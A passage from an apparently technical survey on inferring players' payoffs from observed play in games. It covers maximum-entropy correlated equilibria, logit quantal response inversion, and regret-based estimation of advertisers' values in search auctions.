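The true distribution had a loss of about 2.7. ICE closed over 70 per cent of the gap between logistic regression's loss and that figure for the new highway, nearly 60 per cent for the roadworks, and a little under half in the other two cases. The size of these losses is hard to interpret, because the paper gives about 6.8 for a uniform prediction, but the log loss of a uniform prediction over 16,384 joint actions would be 14 bits. The ranking of the methods doesn't depend on the scale.

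The second test used data on human players from the Market Entry Prediction Competition, which Erev, Ert and Roth organized. Four students at a time decided in each of 50 rounds whether to enter a market. If $E$ of them entered, each entrant received a random payoff averaging $10 - kE$, and those who stayed out received zero on average. The players didn't know $k$, but after each round they also saw what the other choice would have earned them. The full data contain 30,000 observations, but Waugh and colleagues used only the last 25 rounds of each game, when behaviour was likely to be more settled.

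With the true expected payoff as the only feature, ICE predicted play better than logistic regression and smoothed frequencies at every sample size. Logistic regression used the same feature. But this test provides little evidence about how well ICE recovers payoffs, because the researchers supplied them.

Adding summaries of earlier rounds, such as how often players had entered and how much they had earned, improved both methods and narrowed the gap between them. Logistic regression did best with little data, but ICE overtook it with more. In this experiment, the summaries apparently captured much of what the regret constraints had contributed.

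The third test covered mid-scale hotel chains in Texas, such as Holiday Inn and Ramada. In each quarter, each of six chains could open a hotel in a county, close one or do nothing, which makes $3^6 = 729$ joint actions. The data contained 2,205 observations from 40 counties over 15 years. The features described each county's population, income, transport and regulation, and the researchers allocated them to chains in proportion to the number of hotels each chain owned. Because counties differ, the method averaged regret across games as well as over play within each game.

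This test used regret matching and also required average payoffs to match. The baseline was again smoothed frequencies, which had a log loss of 1.582 over all 729 joint actions.

| Method | Improvement over frequencies, all quarters | Improvement when at least one chain acted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Single decision-maker method | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| ICE | 6.3% | 6.3% |

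In over 80 per cent of the observations, no chain opened or closed a hotel. The three methods predicted equally well whether any chain would act, so ICE's advantage came from predicting which one. ICE had 156 more parameters than logistic regression, but the researchers measured all losses on held-out data, so a closer fit to the training data can't explain the result. The 6.3 per cent improvement is still small, and it doesn't show that the chains were close to equilibrium, because regret matching reproduces observed regret whether high or low.

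When Waugh and colleagues removed the regulatory features, logistic regression became worse at predicting whether any chain would act, by 0.0044 (standard error 0.0019). This agrees with Suzuki's earlier finding that regulation affects decisions to build. Regulatory features didn't help ICE predict which chain would act, so Waugh and colleagues suggest that regulation doesn't favour particular chains. The evidence for this is weaker, because a chain acted in fewer than 20 per cent of the 2,205 observations, which may be too few to reveal any favouritism.

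### Maximum entropy with known payoffs

Waugh and colleagues built on earlier work that applied entropy to the forward problem. Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria*, assume that the payoffs are known and compute the correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy. It has the form

$$p(a) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\sum_i \sum_{y \ne a_i} \lambda_i(a_i, y)\,\big[u_i(y, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big]\Big), \qquad \lambda_i(a_i, y) \ge 0.$$

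This formula is of the same kind as Waugh and colleagues', but it has one number for each switch instead of a vector. A number can be positive only if the player is indifferent about that switch. For a ring of 20 drivers with two actions each, 40 numbers describe the distribution over more than a million joint actions.

Maximizing entropy always selects a single equilibrium. Maximizing the players' total payoff instead takes only a linear program, but *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) notes that several equilibria may tie. Ortiz and colleagues also prove that in the maximum-entropy equilibrium, no player could make its own action harder to predict from the others' actions by moving to another correlated equilibrium that leaves the others' behaviour unchanged. This property may appeal to players who want to be unpredictable.

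At the crossing, with the original payoffs, both drivers yield with probability 0.258 in this equilibrium, each goes alone with probability 0.297, and both go with probability 0.148. The drivers do worse than in the mixed Nash equilibrium, colliding more often (0.148 versus 1/9) and each receiving a lower average payoff (4.22 versus 4.67).

ICE can give a very different answer, because it takes regret from observed play. Suppose the observer uses the crossing payoffs as the only feature and sees each joint action other than (go, go) a third of the time. Every switch then changes the payoff by −1/3 on average. If doing nothing doesn't count as a deviation, the prediction must have the same average changes. Only the observed distribution has them, so the observer correctly predicts no collisions. If doing nothing counts, the prediction's average changes can lie anywhere between −1/3 and 0,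 and the prediction is almost the same as the equilibrium of Ortiz and colleagues, with a collision in 15 per cent of crossings.

### Features, computation and the choice between equilibria

The ICE guarantee covers only payoffs that are weighted sums of the chosen features. In the road example, driver 1 may take road 1 because it passes a school. If the observer's only feature is the number of cars, the guarantee doesn't cover regret under payoffs that also depend on passing the school.

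Adding features changes the prediction considerably. If the observer adds a feature for being on road 1, with the same weight for both drivers, the prediction becomes 0.4 for each joint action in which the drivers take different roads and 0.1 for each in which they share one. If each driver has its own weight for road 1, the prediction is exactly the observed distribution. Using too few features loses information about what the players did, while using too many reproduces the errors in the observed data. The observer has to choose the features, and strong rationality provides no test of whether the choice was right.

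Computation also limits the method. The dual problem has few unknowns, but every step of the algorithm requires $Z(\theta)$, a sum over all joint actions. The sum was easy to compute for 729 combinations of hotel decisions, but with many players it becomes as unmanageable as a full payoff table. If each payoff depends on only a few neighbours and the graph is close to a tree, the observer can compute the sum in polynomial time. For more complicated graphs, Ortiz and colleagues suggest random sampling, which gives approximate answers.

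*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that maximizing entropy was slow in large games, and describes maximizing $1 - \sum_a p(a)^2$ instead. This objective also favours even distributions and needs only a quadratic program, but the worst-case guarantee for log loss no longer applies.

Finally, strong rationality treats all distributions with the same regret as equally good. Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that players may consistently prefer some equilibria to others, such as those with a higher total payoff, as in their routing game. Matching average payoffs preserves the total payoff in the observed game, but doesn't explain why the players chose that equilibrium or predict which one they would choose in another game.

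Maximum entropy is a rule for an observer who wants to limit prediction error, and players have no obvious reason to follow it. Ortiz and colleagues hoped that simple learning rules might lead players to the maximum-entropy equilibrium, but in their preliminary experiments play didn't seem to settle on any particular correlated equilibrium.

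## Payoffs inferred from noisy choice

An observer who assumes exact equilibrium must either reject payoffs under which a player sometimes chooses badly or tolerate some regret. A logit quantal response equilibrium allows for bad choices. Players take worse actions less often, by an amount that depends on how much worse they are, so the frequencies carry information about the size of payoff differences as well as their signs.

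### Inverting the logit formula

Let $w(x)$ again be what player 1 expects from action $x$, given player 2's strategy. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, player 1 plays $x$ with probability

$$p_1(x) = \frac{e^{\lambda w(x)}}{\sum_y e^{\lambda w(y)}},$$

and player 2 follows the same rule. The number $\lambda$ is the precision. At $\lambda = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the player concentrates on best responses. The formula holds exactly if the player adds an independent random error to each $w(x)$ and takes the action with the highest total, provided the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a particular skewed bell curve.

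If we divide the formula for $x$ by the one for $y$, the sums cancel. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_1(y)} = \lambda\,[w(x) - w(y)].$$

Suppose driver 1 yields with probability 0.6, driver 2 yields with probability 2/3, and $\lambda = 1$. Driver 1's expected gain from going instead of yielding is $(2g - h)/3$. This must equal $\log(0.4/0.6) = -0.405$, so

$$h = 2g + 1.22.$$

In an exact mixed equilibrium the line was $h = 2g$, which passes through the origin. The new line does not, so all-zero payoffs no longer fit. With those payoffs, a driver wouldn't care what happened and would go half the time, not 40 per cent.

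One observation still leaves a line of possible payoffs. The point $g = 1$, $h = 3.22$ describes a driver who wants to do the opposite of the other driver, and $g = -1$, $h = -0.78$ describes one who wants to match. At $g = -0.3$, $h = 0.62$, yielding is better whatever the other driver does, so the driver goes only by mistake. Exact equilibrium would have ruled out these last payoffs. In general, a player with $m$ actions provides $m-1$ equations, the same number as in a fully mixed Nash equilibrium.

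With noisy choice, however, further assumptions can reveal more about the payoffs than they can under exact equilibrium. Driver 2's play gives $h = 1.5g + 1.73$ for driver 2's own payoffs. If the observer knows that the two drivers have the same payoffs, these payoffs must lie where the two drivers' lines cross, at $g = 1.03$ and $h = 3.28$. Under exact equilibrium the lines would be $h = 2g$ and $h = 1.5g$, which meet only at the origin.

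### Why precision and payoff scale cannot be separated

The precision $\lambda$ always appears multiplied by payoffs, so a driver with $g = 1$, $h = 3.22$ and $\lambda = 1$ behaves exactly like one with $g = 10$, $h = 32.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The observer can't tell whether a driver is careful with little at stake or careless with a lot at stake.

Knowing $\lambda$ does more than fix the units of the payoffs. If $\lambda$ is unknown, the condition becomes $h = 2g + 1.22/\lambda$ for some positive $\lambda$. These lines together fill the half-plane $h > 2g$, so the observer learns only that yielding was the better action for driver 1.

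A known toll can separate the two. If driver 1 pays $t$ for going and the other driver yields with probability $q$, then

$$\log\frac{p_1(\text{go})}{p_1(\text{yield})} = (\lambda g)\,q - (\lambda h)(1-q) - \lambda t.$$

This is linear in the three unknowns $\lambda g$, $\lambda h$ and $\lambda$. Three sufficiently different observations determine them, provided the toll doesn't change how carefully drivers choose.

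Many researchers instead take $\lambda$ from experiments in which the experimenter set the payoffs. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, cite one estimate of 7.6 and others between 4 and 16, for payoffs between 0 and 1. At 7.6, a player chooses an action about 2.1 times as often as one worth 0.1 less. An observer who borrows a value from this range could still misestimate every payoff difference by a factor of up to four.

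### A rank condition for unique payoffs

In a zero-sum game, both players' choices provide equations about the same payoff table. If they have $m$ and $n$ actions, there are $m + n - 2$ equations. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* assumes that the precision is known and that player 1's payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The equations then take the form

$$X\theta = c,$$

where $\theta$ contains the unknown weights. The observer calculates $X$ from the features and the players' strategies, and $c$ from the log-ratios and the precision. The weights are unique exactly when $X$ has rank $d$, meaning that $d$ of its rows are linearly independent. With ten actions each there are 18 equations, so the observer can identify at most 18 weights and never a table of 100 free entries.

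Having enough equations doesn't guarantee full rank. Suppose driver 1 receives $\theta_1$ from driver 2 when driver 1 goes alone, $\theta_2$ when driver 2 goes alone, and nothing otherwise. If driver 1 yields with probability 0.6 and driver 2 with probability 2/3, and $\lambda = 1$, the two equations give $\theta_1 = -0.05$ and $\theta_2 = 1.12$. But if both drivers yield half the time, both equations reduce to $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, so setting both payoffs to 1 or both to 100 would lead to the same play.

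A finite record can hide this failure. Suppose both true weights are 1, so that both drivers yield half the time, but by chance driver 1 yields in 51 per cent of the recorded crossings. The two equations now have a unique solution, but both weights in it are close to −2, so the observer would get the direction of every incentive wrong.

This is a good reason to keep every parameter vector that satisfies the equations to within a tolerance, as the paper's confidence sets do. If the observer needs a single estimate, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* suggests the solution whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. This makes the estimate stable, but the players' true weights need not be small.

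Two simulations of matrix games show the difference between recovering payoffs and recovering play. Each used a precision of 0.5 and between 1,000 and a million recorded joint actions, with 100 repetitions at each sample size. In the first, one player had four actions, the other had six, and the payoffs depended on two weights. The errors in the weights and the payoff table fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded joint actions.

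In the second game, both players had six actions and there were six weights. The estimated weights and payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the equilibrium calculated from them approached the true equilibrium. The paper describes this game as only partially identifiable but doesn't explain why the rank condition fails, even though ten equations could in principle determine six weights. The accurate predictions are not evidence that the estimated payoffs are correct, because every solution of the equations reproduces the observed play.

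### Differentiating through the equilibrium

Direct inversion requires an estimate of how often the players take each action in each game. If traffic and weather change the payoffs every time, the observer may see only one joint action under each set of conditions, too few to estimate these frequencies. The observer can instead compute the equilibrium for trial payoffs, calculate the probability of the recorded actions under it, and adjust the payoffs to raise that probability.

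To know which way to adjust, the observer needs the effect of payoffs on equilibrium play. Let $x$ list all the players' choice probabilities, so that an equilibrium satisfies $x = f(x, \theta)$, where $f$ is the logit formula. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dx}{d\theta} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the payoffs. The inverse matrix accounts for the players' reactions to one another.

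At the crossing with the original payoffs and $\lambda = 1$, both drivers yield 57.1 per cent of the time. Raising $g$ by 0.1 for both would make each driver yield 1.4 percentage points less often if the other didn't react. But the other driver also goes more often, which makes going less attractive, so in equilibrium each yields only 0.8 points less often.

*What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) used this kind of differentiation to learn the payoffs of zero-sum games from play. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) extended it to games with several players whose interests need not be opposed.

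Such games can have more than one logit equilibrium. The original crossing game has one at $\lambda = 1$ and three at $\lambda = 5$. In one of the three, both drivers yield 63 per cent of the time. In the other two, one driver almost always goes and the other almost always yields. The gradient describes how one of these equilibria moves, but the observer can't use it to determine which one the drivers play.

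Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the payoffs. They collect the effects of players' strategies on costs in a matrix $C$ and prove that the equilibrium is unique if $C + C^\top$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $v^\top (C + C^\top) v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is restrictive because an ordinary two-player game, with a payoff table for each player, satisfies it only if the interaction is zero-sum. Other games can satisfy it if each player's costs also rise as that player relies more heavily on one action.

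Their examples are about designing incentives. In one, four rovers cross a square and all prefer the straight path, so they collide in the middle. The method finds costs under which they all take a counterclockwise detour. In the other, it finds costs that lead three drone companies to spread their deliveries across nine areas of Austin. The same calculation could fit costs to observed play, but these examples don't test whether it would recover the true costs.

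### Mistakes that reveal payoffs

Noisy play can reveal payoffs that perfect play would hide. Wu and colleagues study Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. In their example, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays 1** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader plays 2** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

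A perfectly rational follower always plays action 2. The leader then does best with action 2, and learns only that the follower doesn't prefer action 1. A logit follower with $\lambda = 8$ plays action 1 about 31 per cent of the time. Since $\log(0.31/0.69)/8 = -0.1$, the leader can infer that action 1 gives the follower 0.1 less than action 2. This difference matters to the leader, because against this follower action 2 gives the leader −29.9 on average and action 1 gives 31.6.

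The same calculation works for a game of any size. If the leader always plays action $i$, the follower's log-ratios give all the differences between its payoffs in row $i$. A leader with $m$ actions can play each in turn and recover everything except one constant per row, which can't affect the follower's choices. The number of leader strategies needed doesn't depend on how many actions the follower has.

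If the leader sees single actions instead of probabilities, the number of responses needed to estimate the payoff differences to within $\varepsilon/\lambda$ on average grows as

$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of follower actions, $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure, and $\rho$ the smallest positive probability with which the follower takes any action. By contrast, Wu and colleagues report earlier results in which learning the best commitment from perfectly rational responses could take exponentially many observations.

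Noise helps only in moderation. Suppose one of two actions is worth 0.1 less to the follower than the other, and the leader sees 1,000 responses. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the follower chooses almost at random, and the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.13, which is larger than the difference. At $\lambda = 8$ the standard error is 0.009. At $\lambda = 100$ the follower takes the worse action about once in 22,000 responses, so the leader probably won't see it in a sample of 1,000.

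In simulations with ten actions per player, playing each leader action in turn gave more accurate payoff estimates than spreading the same number of responses over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 leader strategies. When the follower nearly always chose the same action, adding some randomness to the leader's strategy helped, but accuracy still fell as $\lambda$ rose further. The simulated followers chose actions according to the logit formula, and the leader knew $\lambda$.

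The leader also has an advantage over most observers because it controls what the follower responds to. When two players move simultaneously, an observer of one equilibrium sees each player respond to only one strategy of the other.

### What the logit form contributes

All these inferences depend on knowing how the errors are distributed. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) shows that if the distribution is unrestricted, quantal response equilibrium can fit almost any behaviour in a single game.

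The crossing shows why. Driver 1 goes 40 per cent of the time and driver 2 yields two thirds of the time. Suppose $g = 5$ and $h = 1$, so going is better for driver 1 by an average of 3. Suppose also that driver 1 misjudges this difference by +6 with probability 0.4 and by −4 with probability 0.6. The error averages zero, and driver 1 goes only when it is +6, which is 40 per cent of the time. Larger errors in the same proportions would produce the same frequency for any other values of $g$ and $h$. We therefore cannot infer anything about the payoffs from the observed frequency.

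Observed play again restricts the possible payoffs under the mild assumption that swapping the errors for the two actions would leave their joint distribution unchanged. The better action must then be at least as common as the worse one, so Driver 1's play implies $h \ge 2g$. The logit formula with unknown $\lambda$ gave almost the same conclusion. With two actions and one observation, the logit form therefore adds practically nothing unless the observer knows the precision.

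With three actions, the logit formula also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between expected payoffs. Suppose a player takes its actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The mild restriction only ranks the actions by expected payoff. Under the logit formula, the gap between the first and second payoffs is 63 per cent of the gap between the second and third, whatever $\lambda$ is.

How far we should trust such distances depends on how rare the actions are. We can see this by comparing logit errors with normal errors for a choice between two actions, measuring the payoff gap in standard deviations of the difference between the errors.

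| How often the player takes the worse action | Gap with normal errors | Gap with logit errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Once in a thousand | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Once in a million | 4.8 | 7.6 |

The two forms nearly agree for common actions. For very rare ones, most of the apparent precision comes from the assumed formula, which limits what a leader can learn from a follower's rarest mistakes, even when the record is long enough to contain them.

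If we assume that the precision $\lambda$ stays the same across games, we can test the logit form by observing several of them. Three observations under different tolls can determine $\lambda g$, $\lambda h$ and $\lambda$, and a fourth may be inconsistent with those values.

### Correlated and logit models in simulated traffic

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues compared a logit model with their correlated-equilibrium estimator and with a method from *An Inverse Correlated Equilibrium Framework for Utility Learning in Multiplayer, Noncooperative Settings* (Bestick, Ratliff and colleagues, 2013). That method looks for payoffs that make the recorded frequencies an approximate correlated equilibrium. It is called ICE but differs from the prediction method of the same name by Waugh and colleagues. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues avoided quantal response equilibrium because it is as hard to compute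 as a Nash equilibrium. That objection applies to methods that solve for the equilibrium repeatedly, but not to direct inversion of observed frequencies.

In their logit model, each driver responds to what the other did last time, not to the other's overall strategy. This process has a single long-run distribution for any finite precision. With the original crossing payoffs and $\lambda = 1$, each driver yields 54.6 per cent of the time in the long run, compared with 57.1 per cent in the quantal response equilibrium. The drivers' actions at any one crossing are independent in the long run, so the model can't reproduce the correlation that a traffic light creates.

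The first two experiments drew joint actions from a correlated equilibrium, in a version of chicken and in a game based on the traffic simulator SUMO. The table gives the average error in the estimated payoff weights after 2,000 observations. For comparison, the last row shows the error from guessing 0.5 for every weight in chicken and zero for every weight in the traffic game.

| Method | Chicken | Traffic |
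|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Correlated-equilibrium estimator | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| Logit estimator | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| Guess | 0.150 | 0.125 |

The correlated-equilibrium estimator did best in both games, as expected, since the data come from the kind of equilibrium it assumes. In chicken, the other two methods barely improved on the guess.

In the game of chicken, the logit estimator's error rose from 0.155 with 500 observations to 0.433 with 1,000, while its fitted precision rose from 0.5 to 2. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the larger error to greater sensitivity to sampling noise. Another possible explanation is that their fitting problem, as written, doesn't fix the scale of the weights, so quadrupling the precision and dividing the weights by four would leave the fit unchanged.

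In a third experiment, simulated drivers followed private signals drawn from a correlated equilibrium. The correlated-equilibrium estimator predicted 86.4 per cent of decisions correctly, and ICE predicted 41.8 per cent. The researchers didn't report a figure for the logit model.

The fourth experiment had no signals, and the drivers' behaviour came from the simulator. The logit model predicted 72.6 per cent of decisions correctly, whether its precision was fixed at 1 or fitted separately for each driver. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues conclude that the logit model is more robust when drivers don't coordinate, but they give no accuracy for the other two methods on these data. Their correlated-equilibrium estimator put all its weight on the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which drivers also act independently, so it might have predicted about as well.

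## Payoffs inferred from players who are still learning

The methods described so far assume that play has settled into a stable pattern, even if the players make mistakes. Syrgkanis, in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Econometrics*, doubts this assumption for online markets, where players typically don't know every detail of the game and learn what an action is worth only by taking it. An observer can instead make the weaker assumption that each player learns to do about as well on average as they would have done by always taking the best single action.

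### From vanishing regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose the players have played $T$ rounds, with joint action $a^t$ in round $t$. Player $i$'s total regret is what it would have gained by committing to the best fixed action from the start:

$$R_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \right].$$

Let $p_T(a)$ be the share of rounds in which the players chose $a$. If we group the rounds by joint action and divide by $T$, we get

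$$\frac{R_i(T)}{T} = \max_{a_i'} \sum_a p_T(a) \left[ u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a) \right].$$

The right side is the largest expected regret for a fixed deviation under $p_T$. The frequencies therefore satisfy player $i$'s coarse inequalities up to an error of $R_i(T)/T$. If this error tends to zero for every player, the frequencies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because the expected regrets change continuously with $p_T$. The frequencies may never converge to a single equilibrium in that set.

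Many simple learning rules achieve this, whatever the other players do. One is multiplicative weights, in which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to an exponential function of the total payoff it would have earned so far. With $m$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected total regret is at most about $\sqrt{T\log m}$, so the expected average regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

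The remaining regret can matter a great deal in a short record. At the crossing, payoffs range from 0 to 7, so the bound is seven times larger, or about 0.19 per crossing after 900 crossings. Suppose each joint action other than (go, go) occurred 300 times. In exact equilibrium, driver 1's gains would satisfy $0 \le g \le h$. An observer who allows for the remaining regret can conclude only that

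$$-0.58 \;\le\; g \;\le\; h + 0.58.$$

After 90,000 crossings with the same frequencies, 0.58 would fall to 0.058.

### The values of advertisers who are learning to bid

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used this weaker assumption to estimate what a click is worth to advertisers on a search engine. Each time someone searches, a generalized second-price auction allocates the advertising positions on the page. It ranks advertisers by their bids, multiplied by a score for each advertiser, and higher positions usually get more clicks. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks its ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept its position.

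The observer sees the bids and the auction rules, and can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought and what they would have cost. The only unknown is the advertiser's value per click, $v$, which stays constant throughout the record. Let $\Delta P(b)$ and $\Delta C(b)$ be the changes in average clicks and average cost if the advertiser had always bid $b$. Its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ if

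$$v\,\Delta P(b) \;\le\; \Delta C(b) + \varepsilon \qquad \text{for every bid } b.$$

Nekipelov and colleagues find all pairs $(v, \varepsilon)$ that satisfy these inequalities, rather than fixing $\varepsilon$ in advance. Each inequality is linear in $v$ and $\varepsilon$, so the set of pairs is convex, like the consistent sets in earlier sections. For any given $\varepsilon$, the possible values of $v$ form an interval, which may be empty.

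For example, suppose an advertiser can make three bids, with the following results per 100 searches.

| Fixed bid | Clicks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 20 | 40 |
| High | 30 | 90 |

The advertiser bids low half the time and high half the time, while its competitors' behaviour stays the same. It gets 20 clicks per 100 searches at a cost of 50. The three inequalities, in order, are

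$$v \ge 4 - \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad \varepsilon \ge 10, \qquad v \le 4 + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}.$$

No value explains this record with a regret below 10, because the middle bid would have brought the same number of clicks for 10 less. At $\varepsilon = 10$, any value from 3 to 5 fits. If the advertiser had always made the middle bid, the same values would fit with no regret.

Unlike the payoff tables in earlier sections, this set has a natural scale because the observer knows the cost in money. A value of zero also fits poorly, since it would require a regret of at least 40.

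Nekipelov and colleagues choose the point with the lowest relative regret, which is the share of the best fixed bid's profit that the advertiser missed. This measure makes large and small advertisements comparable. In the example, that point is $v = 5$, where the advertiser earned 50 and could have earned 60, a relative regret of one sixth. At $v = 3$, it earned 10 and could have earned 20, a relative regret of one half.

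The rule tends to favour high values. When some regret is unavoidable, it never selects a lower value than minimizing absolute regret would, because a lower value would reduce profit without reducing regret. It can therefore overstate how far advertisers bid below their true value.

The observer can estimate the set from a sample of $N$ auctions. If average clicks and costs don't change too steeply with the bid, the Hausdorff distance between the estimate and the true set shrinks in proportion to $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$. Halving the error takes roughly eight times as many auctions. An earlier method that assumed equilibrium converged at a rate of $N^{-1/3}$, so dropping that assumption slows convergence by only a logarithmic factor.

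Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine accounts in one industry that changed their bids often. Some changed them several times an hour, so the accounts probably used software. Each account contained many listings, which are separate advertisements with their own bids. In a typical account, the average bid was about 60 per cent of the estimated value.

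About 30 per cent of the listings had almost no regret, or negative regret, meaning that the changing bids did better than any fixed bid would have. For the rest, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. The paper takes this to mean that half the listings had reached a stable state, although the 30 per cent figure suggests fewer. Among listings with noticeable regret, those with more regret had bids slightly further below their estimated value. This might reflect experimentation by the bidding software, but the selection rule could also contribute, since it raises estimated values only where some regret remains.

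*Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) shows the same kind of set for bidders who often changed their bids in six markets. Neither dataset includes the advertisers' true values, so the accuracy of the estimates remained unknown.

### Tests on bidders with known values

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the method on people whose values they had assigned. In each of 24 sessions, five participants bid in 1,500 simulated auctions over 25 minutes. Each participant in a session had a different value per click, either 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins. Some knew their value, while others had to work it out from their earnings.

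Half the sessions used the generalized second-price auction. The others used a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which sets prices so that bidding one's true value is always optimal. Even in the VCG auction, participants did not settle on stable bids, and in every condition they changed their bids more often as the session went on.

Nisan and Noti treated the first half of each session as a learning phase and measured regret over the remaining 750 auctions. In each condition, participants earned about 10 to 20 per cent less than their best fixed bids would have earned. But participants with the highest value lost less than 6 per cent, while those with the lowest lost more than half. Participants with low values kept bidding too much, perhaps because the optimal bid would usually have left them in a poor position. Since the experimenters assigned values at random, a difference in ability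 can't explain why these participants did worse.

They estimated each participant's value as the one that minimized absolute regret, and compared this method with three that assume equilibrium. The one for the VCG auction used the participant's average bid as the estimate. Of the two for the generalized second-price auction, one assumed that each participant's average bid was a best response to the distribution of the others' bids, and the other assumed that the bids in each auction formed a particular Nash equilibrium. The table shows the root mean square error as a percentage of the true value.

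| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Least regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Second-price | Least regret | 25.5% |
| Second-price | Best response | 28.9% |
| Second-price | Particular Nash equilibrium | 30.6% |

Only the difference between least regret and the particular Nash equilibrium was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The weaker assumption therefore did not reduce accuracy, but none of the methods was very accurate. Guessing 33 for everyone would have given an error of 30.7 per cent, and the best single guess, 28.5, an error of 26.7 per cent. These guesses require knowing the range of values, but they show how little any of these methods could infer about individual values from the second-price bids.

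The errors were largest for participants with low values. In the VCG auction, the error was around 40 per cent for the lowest value and 13 per cent for the highest. The method can't distinguish participants who bid too much from those who value clicks more highly, so overbidding raises its estimate of their value. For the same reason, low regret at the estimated value is weak evidence that someone has learned to bid well. In the Bing results, regret is calculated at the value that minimizes relative regret, whereas Nisan and Noti could calculate it at the true value.

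Their proposed refinement uses the regret of every possible value, not just the one with the least:

$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_v v/R(v)}{\sum_v 1/R(v)},$$

where $R(v)$ is the regret the participant would have had with value $v$. Values with little regret count most, but the others still have some weight. This significantly reduced the error. Nisan and Noti also corrected estimates according to each participant's usual position in the auction. For example, they divided estimates for those usually in last place by 1.37. That reduced errors too, but they had calculated the correction from the true values of the same participants, so it shows only how much such a correction might achieve.

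They later developed the refinement into a method called quantal regret, which assumes only that people are more likely to act in ways that leave them with less regret. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) reports that it was significantly more accurate than minimizing regret, both in these auctions and in experiments with two-player games. She then compared it with four methods based on behavioural models of equilibrium, including quantal response equilibrium. Each method had to recover one hidden payoff in a game with two actions per player when the other seven were known. The behavioural methods came close to the true payoff more often but also made some large errors, so quantal regret had the lower mean squared error.

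### What frequencies leave out

The coarse inequalities depend only on how often each joint action occurred, although the order of the rounds can reveal more about a player who is learning. If driver 1 goes alone for 50 crossings and driver 2 then goes alone for 50, the frequencies are the same as under a traffic light, but there may have been no signal.

An observer can recover some of this information if a learning rule limits regret throughout the record. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* that if a rule keeps total regret below some bound at round $T$ against any opponents, it also keeps regret below that bound at every earlier round. Otherwise, an opponent could push regret above the bound and then make all later payoffs zero, so regret would still be above the bound at round $T$.

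Suppose driver 1 yields at all of 100 crossings, while driver 2 yields at 50 and goes at 50. Driver 1's total regret for not having gone is $50g - 50h$. Driver 1's rule keeps total regret below 10, so the frequencies imply only that $g \le h + 0.2$. The true values, $g = 1$ and $h = 2$, satisfy this inequality.

If driver 2 yielded at the first 50 crossings, the observer can also apply the bound halfway through. Driver 1's regret is then $50g$, so $g$ is at most 0.2. A driver with $g = 1$ would have started going much earlier.

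If driver 2 instead went at the first 50 crossings, the true values still fit. Driver 1 would have lost a total of 100 by going at those crossings, so its regret for not going is −100 at that point. Missing a gain of 1 at each of the next 50 crossings raises that regret only to −50. Driver 1 could yield another 60 times before exceeding the bound.

This also shows the risk of discarding an early learning phase. An observer who kept only the last 50 crossings would see driver 1 repeatedly miss a gain of $g$, and might conclude that $g$ is at most 0.2. But the bound covers regret from the start of play, so a player who did well early on can make large mistakes later without exceeding it.

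### Paying players to reveal their payoffs

An observer who can pay the players can create informative situations instead of waiting for them to arise. The tolls considered earlier were changes that the observer only knew about, whereas Zhang and colleagues study a principal who chooses the changes and adjusts them in response to play.

In each round, the principal sets a non-negative payment for each of a player's actions and sends every player a private signal. The players choose without seeing the payments, and the principal observes their mixed strategies. The principal could instead observe only their actions, with a small allowance for chance. The principal knows only that each player's regret after any one signal is at most $C\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$, not which learning rules the players use.

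Raising the payment for an action until the player switches to it does not work. As we saw at the crossing, a player with very negative regret may not respond to new payments for a long time.

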